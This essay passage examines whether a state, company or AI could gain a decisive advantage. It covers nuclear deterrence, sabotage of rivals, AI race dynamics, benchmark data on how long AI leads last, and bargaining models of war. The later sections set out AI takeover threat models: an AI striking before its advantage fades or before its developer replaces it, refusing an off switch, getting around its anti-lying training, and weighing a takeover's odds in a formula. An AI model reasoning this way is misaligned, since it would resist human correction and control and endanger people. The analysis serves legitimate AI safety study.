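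In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment considered whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation. AI might help an attacker find the other side's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or improve missile defenses, but the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success before it tries.

Submarines are the hardest target. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies must listen for submarines, which are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and steer underwater drones to follow each submarine. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys.

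One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If these chances are independent, it has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. A single mistake could also affect all ten attacks, for example if the attacker's AI had learned to track decoys.

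Missile launchers on trucks look more vulnerable. Militaries have many pictures of them, and AI is good at searching large collections of satellite images for a known shape. But a defender can cover roads with netting, build fake launchers, or move the real ones at night and under cloud cover. Many of these defenses are cheap, so a country far behind in AI could still use them.

An attack on communications may be more promising, since commanders in a bunker 700 meters underground still need a network to send orders. The attacker can't rehearse this against the real target either. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's prediction that the plan would work. A 95% success rate would not be good enough, because it would leave 50 of 1,000 warheads.

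The argument is persuasive for AI that improves what militaries already do. It is weaker for a fast takeoff, because we can't list the countermeasures to a weapon nobody has invented. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the outcome depends on whether one side's AI advances faster than the other side can adapt. A defender could see a network of sensors across the ocean and would have time to respond, but might have no warning of an AI that got much better at interpreting existing intelligence. Even then, the attacker would have to test the system, rewrite its military plans and train people to carry them out, which would probably take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

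Nuclear deterrence also offers a government no protection against a coup, whose leaders would acquire the arsenal instead of having to defeat it.

### Sabotage by rivals

A country that feared a rival's strategic monopoly might act before finding out whether its own submarines would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues think any state that openly attempts such a monopoly should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

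Rivals could begin by spying. They could then bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with the training data, or quietly damage a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or the cooling system, and finally hit the data center with missiles. Building the data center underground would take three to five times as long as building above ground and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would also give saboteurs years to interfere with the construction.

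If this is right, the actors with the best chance of outgrowing the world would also find it hardest to avoid opposition. A state with nuclear weapons has some protection, because a rival that fires missiles at its data centers risks a nuclear war, but a company without a government behind it does not.

Historical precedent gives less reason to expect that rivals would act. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, is a better precedent for sabotage, but its target was a much weaker state. Rivals would also have to recognize when to attack, and there may be no obvious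 point if AI improves gradually and the same data centers serve ordinary customers.

### Does racing defeat itself?

Some people conclude that their country must get superintelligence before an enemy does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

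If winning the AI race would give the leader complete military superiority, its rivals have good reason to go to war to prevent it. They might hold back if they could steal the leader's work and keep up, but then the leader would not gain a decisive advantage. They might also hold back if they did not understand what the winner would gain, but then they would not be racing. Or they might think they could win themselves, but then the race would be so close that anyone who slowed down for safety would risk losing.

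A leader that gets through all this would own a system that can defeat the world's armies, including its own, so its army could not protect it if it lost control of the system. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could stage a coup and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better on average by holding back unless it thinks the other is more than 8 in 9 likely to race.

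The numbers are invented, and fear of a rival can change the result. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, with results just as bad for Americans, so the United States builds it. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10%, which requires a way to check that China is complying. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful when companies develop their most advanced models for ordinary customers and run them in ordinary data centers.

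Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar case but also question whether winning the race would give the winner a DSA. If AI at level 30 can defeat AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29, then reaching level 30 first does not give its owner a DSA over a competitor at level 29. The competitor might also steal the model or sabotage the project before the gap grew large, and slow progress in manufacturing and robotics might delay the leader's weapons.

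They add that making AI follow its owner's intentions would remove only one of several dangers. The owner might still misuse it, a rival might still start a war, and people might still hand over more and more decisions to AI until they had no control left. A race leaves less time to develop laws and treaties to deal with these problems.

The two lines of argument partly conflict, because the less decisive the first superintelligence would be, the less reason rivals have to start a war over it. But governments act on what they believe, so a country could provoke a war by racing for an advantage that turned out not to exist.

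### Promising not to use the advantage

A leader might try to reassure its rivals without giving up its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

Ordinary promises work badly here because governments usually keep their word partly out of fear that others will punish them, and a state with a DSA would have little to fear. Its intentions might also change once it had so much power, or a new government might not share them. Spending a lot of money now to show good faith doesn't help much either. An aggressive government would spend just as much to avoid a war until it was strong enough to attack, since it has even more to gain by waiting than a peaceful one.

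The problem is easier if rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a DSA is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it against them. Together these make a 12.5% chance of disaster. If reassurance cuts the last figure to 20%, the total falls to 5%, which might be low enough that the rival would not risk a war. Congress could reassure rivals by, for example, tightening its control over military first strikes and covert action, and developers could help by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern their AI.

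Making an attack impossible would be more convincing. The United States could build AI that refused to help with one, but users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would also have to check that there was no second, secret system without the restriction. And an AI that only did peaceful research might still discover something the military could use.

Patell and Guest also suggest putting valuable property under another country's control. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This would give the leader a reason to behave well for as long as it needed those chips. A leader with overwhelming military power might take them back by force, so the host would have to be able to destroy them as soon as an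 attack began. Few governments would agree to this today, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would unless the danger of war seemed much greater.

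## How long leads in AI last

An actor that wants to outgrow or defeat everyone else has to stay ahead long enough to do it. Bostrom and Kokotajlo estimated how long such a lead might last by looking at atomic bombs, satellites and warships. Several companies have since spent years racing to build the same kind of AI, and independent testers score most of the models they release, so we can now use evidence from AI itself.

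### The gap between the leading companies

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering it. One point therefore equals a little less than a month of progress.

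On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. At the usual rate of progress, a five-point gain takes just over four months. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, and Epoch found that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have had the new model nearly ready, which means Anthropic was never four months ahead.

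Epoch's data include 12 earlier records, set between September 2024 and April 2026. A different company matched each one after 16 to 216 days, with a median of about three and a half months. Google's two records lasted 16 and 23 days. OpenAI's o3 lasted longest, at seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks, which is well inside the index's margin of error. Globaia, a website that uses the same data, counts 12 changes of leader since March 2023, or one every three to four months.

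Who is ahead also depends on the test. When Epoch graded the two newest models by hand on tasks from its own work, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable. But on a test of long professional assignments, according to OpenAI, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable at about 5% of the cost per task. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable leads on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index at its most expensive setting, but only ties at a cheaper one. A company with a DSA based on generally better AI would presumably lead on nearly every test.

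Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly thinks that the top American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These leads are near the short end of the range that Bostrom found in the Cold War.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can run them. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which companies offer only as a service, shows roughly how long a leader can keep an ability to itself.

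The engineer Sebastian Raschka measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model had first scored as well. Most of the lags were between two and six months, according to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, its predecessor Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The lag then grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind.

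Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months. Much of the difference is probably due to Epoch's method, which counts back only to the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. An open model can therefore be a few points behind and still count as level.

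The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest, because developers can train their models on the test questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten months when they are private.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months. The length of the tasks that the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a model 4.4 months behind can do tasks a little more than half as long. This lead is useful in business, but it seems far too small to make conquest possible.

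Mozilla advocates for open models, but it points out that most people couldn't run the best of them. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips in its setup for it. A small actor would have to use something like Inkling-Small, from the startup Thinking Machines, which has a compressed version that fits on one high-end chip. In July 2026, Inkling-Small scored about the same on Epoch's index as OpenAI's GPT-5 had 11 months earlier. Someone with a single chip is therefore about a year behind the leaders and would face defenders with much better AI.

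### What the public scores leave out

All these comparisons are between released models. Developers use and test their models before selling them, so the leading companies have stronger models that the public can't see.

The first company to release a model may not be the one that is ahead. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in May after testing, while another finishes an equally good model in March and releases it in April. The second company would seem to be a month ahead even though it is two months behind.

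This problem may soon get worse. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. If its internal models improve during the pause, the public index will still show no progress by Anthropic. The same would happen with a company that "went quiet" as Kokotajlo described.

Tests of finished models also can't detect a better training method that only one company knows about and hasn't yet used on a large model. The public scores are good evidence that no company has kept a long lead while continuing to sell its best models, but much weaker evidence about a company that stops selling them.

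### A model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The model never held the record on Epoch's public index, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first from late April until June.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests of hacking ability, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest public competitor was closer to four months than seven.

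*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found the model more capable than earlier ones. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three out of ten attempts, which no other model had done before.

Outsiders still disagreed about whether Anthropic had a lead. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that independent tests suggested a version of GPT-5.5 was just as powerful as Mythos Preview. Epoch later explained that some comparisons had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. If experts can disagree for two months about a model that its maker has announced and let others test, a government could easily miss a lead that a company is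 trying to hide.

The advantage was also narrow. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at finding them. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

Anthropic only partly hoarded the model. It helped possible victims prepare, whereas a company planning to attack would have kept the model secret. In May, 21 notable organizations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, although some of this increase probably came from higher spending on the search. Each flaw they fixed made the model slightly less useful as a weapon. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards against misuse, so the restricted period lasted only two months.

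Mythos Preview gives some support to Sotala's argument that one crucial ability matters more than a general lead. Its owner was months ahead of the public in the ability to break into computers, while the general race was much closer. A less scrupulous owner might have used that ability to do enormous damage. But taking over the world would have required much more than breaking into computers, and the owner was already one of the world's richest AI companies.

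### What makes leads shorter

Davidson worries that competitors would train their models on answers from the leader's models. This practice, called distillation, is already the subject of a political dispute. In July 2026, within a week of Moonshot releasing Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, according to the Japanese site @IT.

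People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now compete for first place. A researcher who has worked on a successful project knows which approaches failed, and even without documents or code, that knowledge can save a new employer months of experiments.

Catching up can take much less computing than leading. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ computer operations to train Grok 4. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the index with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly one 86th as many. Epoch calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Moonshot needed less than an eighth as much computing. A follower can copy what has already worked, though, so Moonshot might not have been able to lead with the same amount of computing.

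Publishing the weights helps followers even more, because they can start from a finished model. However, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarized in @IT, developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

Stealing a closed model's weights could eliminate a lead overnight, provided the thief had the computers to run the model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against both theft and distillation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems. The fixes are reassuring, but before them a skilled thief would probably have had many ways to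 begin an attack.

### What makes leads longer

Each new generation of models costs more to train and run, so fewer companies can compete. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. A startup can copy an old model cheaply, but it can't make up for this gap in spending with a clever idea.

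Governments can widen the gap by restricting the sale of chips. Chinese companies have used chips they can't import by renting computing power from data centers abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centers entirely.

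Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its major releases have been about six months apart. K3 was about three months behind the best closed models when it came out. K3 will be about nine months behind just before its successor arrives if the next major release takes six months, and about 15 months behind if it takes a year. Moonshot can release smaller updates in between, as it did with K3.1 Pro, but slower training would probably make those less impressive too.

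A 15-month lag would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, but it would not bring any single American company much closer to a DSA, because its American competitors would still have their chips. The rule mainly helps the United States as a whole, which already had far more computing power than China.

### Why delaying one company changes so little

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is about two fifths of the three and a half months that a competitor typically needed to match a record on Epoch's index.

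In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because another company might reach those capabilities first. Suppose Anthropic would have been first, with a competitor ten days behind. If Anthropic stops for six weeks, the competitor gets there first instead, and the world gains ten days. If the competitor would have been first anyway, the world gains nothing. With a one in three chance that Anthropic would have been first, the average gain is a little over three days.

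Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which UA.News says will make up for part of the delay. Its competitors can keep working at full speed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

The estimate is evidence that no company currently has a decisive lead. If Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else, a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by close to six weeks.

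### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Leads of a few months could become much more important if AI did most of the research. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). By November, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had been waiting for. Amodei says AI can't yet build a successor without human help but may be able to soon.

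These statements show that AI is doing a lot of the work, but none gives a figure for how much faster the research goes. Having AI write 80% of its code doesn't make a company five times as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. If programming takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long as before, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. To make the whole project ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up nearly all of the other steps too.

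Epoch's index provides a rough check on whether AI has greatly sped up research. If it had, the record score should have started rising faster. Instead, the record rose in a fairly straight line between September 2024 and the summer of 2026, even though AI wrote more and more of the code and companies spent more and more on computing. Perhaps AI sped up research but the remaining problems got harder, and the two effects cancelled out.

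The record rose roughly twice as fast as usual in the five months between Fable 5, which scored about 162, and Fable 5.2 in November. This might be the first sign of acceleration, but one unusually good model wouldn't establish a new trend. Epoch also changed how it calculates the index on November 4, so we can't safely compare scores from before and after the change. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 in the older data and 122 in the newer.

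### When a few months would be enough

The table shows how much faster progress would have to be for a lead to meet Kokotajlo's 30-year rule, or for the leader to finish a fast takeoff before the follower starts, as in Bostrom's argument. The figures for Bostrom's case are based on a guess that the remaining research would take five years at the present pace.

| Clock-time lead | Speed-up needed for the lead to equal 30 years | Speed-up needed to do five years of research within the lead |
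|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1,370 times | 228 times |
| 3.5 months | 103 times | 17 times |
| 7 months | 51 times | 9 times |
| 12 months | 30 times | 5 times |

The middle column covers everything that matters in a war, including factories, so faster AI research alone would not be enough. The last column covers only AI research and is easier to imagine. If the lead were a typical three and a half months, research would have to become about 17 times as fast. Progress over the past two years suggests that AI has so far sped up research by far less than that.

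The last column is also calculated as if the follower got no help from AI until it reached the point where the leader started. But the follower's AI would be only a few months behind the leader's and would speed up its research too. Take two companies that are 3.5 months apart, and suppose AI makes the leader's research twice as fast and the follower's 1.8 times as fast. After a year the leader is almost six months ahead, measured at the old pace of research. At its faster pace, the follower could cover that distance in 3.3 months, so the lead in calendar time has shrunk slightly. It would shrink further if the follower could also use the leader's published ideas, as in Kokotajlo's correction.

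If AI instead makes the leader 20 times as fast and the follower only ten times as fast, then after one year the leader is ahead by more than ten years of progress at the old pace, and the follower needs just over a year to reach the leader's current position. A lead therefore grows when the leader's AI is much better at research than the follower's, or when the leader can run many more copies of it, but not when AI speeds both up about equally.

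A company might create such a difference by keeping its best model for its own research while its competitors used older ones. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If developers had to wait that long before using each model to help build the next, they could produce at most about four to six generations a year, and a company three and a half months ahead of its nearest competitor would be only one or two generations ahead.

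## Whether an actor able to take over would try

If a company or a state got far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, it would still have to decide whether to use its advantage. The United States may have faced this choice between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### The American nuclear monopoly

*Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened to destroy the Soviet nuclear program, carrying out the threat if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann supported preventive war, as did Bertrand Russell at times. Alternatively, the United States could have used the monopoly to bring about a world government that alone had nuclear weapons.

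In 1946 the United States tried a mild version of the second approach when it proposed the Baruch Plan. The United States would hand over its nuclear weapons to an international agency under the United Nations. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their veto on nuclear matters, so that a country that broke the rules couldn't block its own punishment. The offer seemed generous to many Americans, but to Moscow it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. Stalin saw that the United States and its allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union, and the plan collapsed.

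The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of the explosion, but according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over.

It is unclear whether the United States ever had a DSA that it chose not to use. A reader of Grace's guide doubted that it had one, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941–1942. The reader thought that losing a few more cities would only have provoked the Soviet Union to overrun the rest of Europe. Another reader thought the Americans could have won by making more bombs while the Soviet Union was still off balance. If the first reader was right, the United States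 may have held back partly because it might have lost, and we can't infer what it would have done if victory had been certain.

### Why people hold back

Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use a DSA, and doubts that they would all apply to an AI. One is that people usually benefit less from each addition to what they have. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss that would double it, and a state will rarely risk all its territory to gain 10% more. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might value the second half of the world's resources as much as the first, so it would accept any bet with favorable odds. An AI that wanted only to run one factory well would have much less use for the rest of the world.

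People who seize power together also have to worry that a faction of them will turn against the rest. An AI that was truly one agent would not have this problem, though a group of different AI systems might.

The last reason is the harm and expense of an attack. Dialogue Review points out that a first strike in the late 1940s would have meant bombing about 20 Soviet cities, which would have been a moral catastrophe and cost an enormous amount of money. A country with much better technology might be able to disarm everyone else without killing anybody. This is a reason to worry about people as well as AI, because a government that would never destroy 20 cities might still disable its enemies' weapons.

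### The case for trade

Barnett thinks that even an AI strong enough to take over would usually do better by obeying the law and getting rich. In an outline posted in April 2024, he argued that war uses up resources, that the attacker might lose, and that there is little to gain from defeating people too weak to be a threat. Suppose AI systems own 99 of the world's 100 units of resources and people own the last one. A war that used up five of the AI systems' units would leave them worse off even if they were certain to win.

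In the discussion under Leong's post, Barnett added that this doesn't depend on the AI caring about anybody. Economists often model people, companies and countries as entirely selfish, but these models don't predict constant war. Barnett also found that most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade with ordinary humans, even if the engineered humans became far more intelligent. Others explain this by the values the two groups would share, but Barnett thinks the cost of war is enough to explain it.

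One participant in the discussion of Barnett's outline replied that people would still be an indirect threat, because they could build new AI systems with different goals. The AI that owns 99 units would then be fighting to protect those 99 as well as to gain the last one, so giving up five units might be reasonable.

### How the bargaining model works

Barnett relies on a standard model of war from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why countries fight when both would be better off settling beforehand and avoiding the losses of war.

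Suppose two sides dispute 100 units of resources. The stronger side would win a war with probability 0.9, the winner would take everything, and the war would cost each side 5. On average, the stronger side gets

0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

from fighting, and the weaker side gets

0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5.

Any split that gives the stronger side between 85 and 95 is therefore better for both than war. In general, if the stronger side wins with probability *p*, and the stronger and weaker sides' losses from war are *a* and *b* as fractions of the prize, the range for the stronger side's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. A range exists however strong one side is, so Barnett thinks the model also applies to very unequal opponents.

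The model assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither enjoys gambling. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold, though Hitler may have been an exception to the second.

Even when the model predicts peace, the terms may be very bad for the weaker side. If each side has 50 units today and one gains a 90% chance of winning a war, it can demand another 35 to 45 units, and the other side does better by giving them up than by fighting. If its chance is 99.9% and it would lose only 0.1 units to the fighting, it will accept no less than 99.8 of the 100 units. A DSA could therefore let its holder take nearly everything without fighting, and nothing in the model prevents this.

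The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), partly inspired by a comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai, applies Fearon's model to AI with roughly human-level power. It excludes AI that is dramatically stronger than people, because such an AI would have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants. The greater the difference in power, the less the stronger side loses by fighting. Barnett's argument is therefore weakest when an actor has a DSA, which is the case that matters most here.

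### Disagreeing about who would win

Wei Dai's first objection, in the discussion under Leong's post, was that the two sides may disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance, while people think they have a 50% chance. With the same costs as before, the AI side wants at least 94 units and people want at least 45, which adds up to 139 when only 100 are available. No settlement is possible at these costs if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 110%.

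The size of the prize matters too. Another participant in the discussion of Barnett's outline argued that an AI able to capture most of the sun's energy would consider the damage from a war on Earth negligible, even if rebuilding took 50 years. If the prize is 10,000 units and war still costs each side only 5, both sides are still better off with some splits than with war, but the range of those splits is only 10 units wide. The two sides would then fail to agree if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 100.1%.

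Talking doesn't always resolve such disagreements. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. As Fearon explains, Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast about its army, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. An AI would have the same difficulty. If it showed people the software flaw it intended to use against them, they would fix it.

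Goldstein expects people and AI to be especially likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody has ever fought such a war, and there is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning one. Barnett replied to Wei Dai that people are already irrational and still spend most of their time at peace. He accepted that a war with AI was plausible, perhaps more than 10% likely, but did not think it was the default.

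### Promises that the stronger side can't make

Wei Dai thought war was more likely to come from a lack of trust. If people made peace with an AI that was becoming more powerful, they would have no way to know that it wouldn't take everything from them later.

To see how this can cause a war, suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. People have a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. The winner takes everything from then on, and a war costs each side 5. For people, fighting now is worth

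0.6 × 200 − 5 = 115.

If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year, and next year the AI will need to offer them only about 5, for a total of about 105. So they do better by attacking now, even if the AI offers them everything it has this year.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 80 units this year and 40 next year. People would get 120 instead of the 115 they could expect from war, and the AI would get 80 instead of 75. But next year the AI would be strong enough to break the deal, so people have no reason to believe its promise. In Fearon's account, the side that is losing power attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the same problem could lead a state to attack a rival that was about to build superintelligence.

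Some disputes would be about power itself. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. An AI that let people install one would be weaker in every later dispute, so it might refuse even if it had no objection to the other terms. People might likewise refuse to give an AI a limited right to improve itself, because that would weaken them in every later dispute.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that tools for examining the inner workings of AI systems might make it possible to check their commitments. This might work well between AI systems that could all use the tools, but people might have to rely on an AI to tell them what the tools had found. Wei Dai asked how people would know that the AI's report wasn't a trick.

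He also expected people to lose their property after making peace, perhaps gradually through scams, blackmail and theft. By then they would consume a lot and produce very little, and classes in that position have often been dispossessed or killed, as landlords were after communist takeovers. Barnett's hope that the law would protect people depends on somebody powerful having a reason to enforce it.

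### Using an advantage before it disappears

An AI could also be the side that is losing power. If it has a 60% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year, then by the same calculation it does better to attack now.

A participant in the discussion of Barnett's outline suggested one reason an AI able to take over might try. Powerful AI would probably help people quickly learn how to give AI systems the goals they want. An AI with other goals might therefore suspect that its advantage was temporary. It might also expect its developer to replace it with a newer model that would do even less to advance its goals.

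A peaceful deal might take too long. If AI systems acquired more than 95% of the world's capital within a few years but had no vote, governments might tax or seize it. Giving AI systems political power would require major changes to democracy, since one vote per person makes little sense for systems that can copy themselves. An AI that planned a surprise attack would also lose the surprise if it negotiated first.

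Barnett rejected the assumption that AI systems with unwanted goals would all be on one side. But he thought this argument for a violent takeover was much stronger than the others he had heard. He proposed making institutions flexible enough to offer AI systems a compromise before they had reason to revolt. This would have to happen early, because an AI that expects its developer to delete it next month can't wait for institutions to change slowly.

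### When success is likely but not certain

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out conditions an AI would have to meet to choose takeover. It would have to be able to make and follow plans, consider takeover as one of them, and care about results far enough in the future that it had time to gain power and use it.

Whether the AI then tried would depend on five things: how good its best peaceful option was, how much it wanted the power it would gain, how much it objected to what it would have to do to get it, how likely it was to succeed, and how bad failure would be. In a 2025 version of the framework, Carlsmith compares the AI's choice to that of an employee who has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it, but would then have to leave her normal life and hide in another country. Her choice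 depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, but also on whether she likes her job, objects to stealing and fears getting caught.

We can turn this into a rough formula. Let *S* be the value of the AI's best peaceful option, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *V* the value of succeeding, after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about the methods. The AI should try if its chance of success is greater than

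(*S* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

Suppose failure is worth 0 to the AI, success 101, and the peaceful option 100. The AI then needs about a 99% chance of success for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile. A 50% chance is enough if the peaceful option is worth only 50, and a 1% chance is enough if it is worth 1.

Bostrom imagined an AI that had to make at least one paperclip and took over the world so it could keep checking that it had really made one. Such an AI gains almost nothing from a takeover, so it should try only if it is almost certain to succeed. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies on cases like this, where the AI can take over very easily and in many different ways. It doesn't have to worry about failure, so even a slight preference for more power is enough to make it try. It can also get around its own scruples. For example, if its developers trained it never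 to lie, it might find a route to power that didn't count as lying.

If the AI could take over only by hacking data centers and lying to people, even fairly crude training against both might be enough to stop it. Whether it would try also depends on the state of the world afterwards. Carlsmith observes that someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom but not the wasteland left after bombing it. An AI that needed other AI systems' help would have to share what it won.

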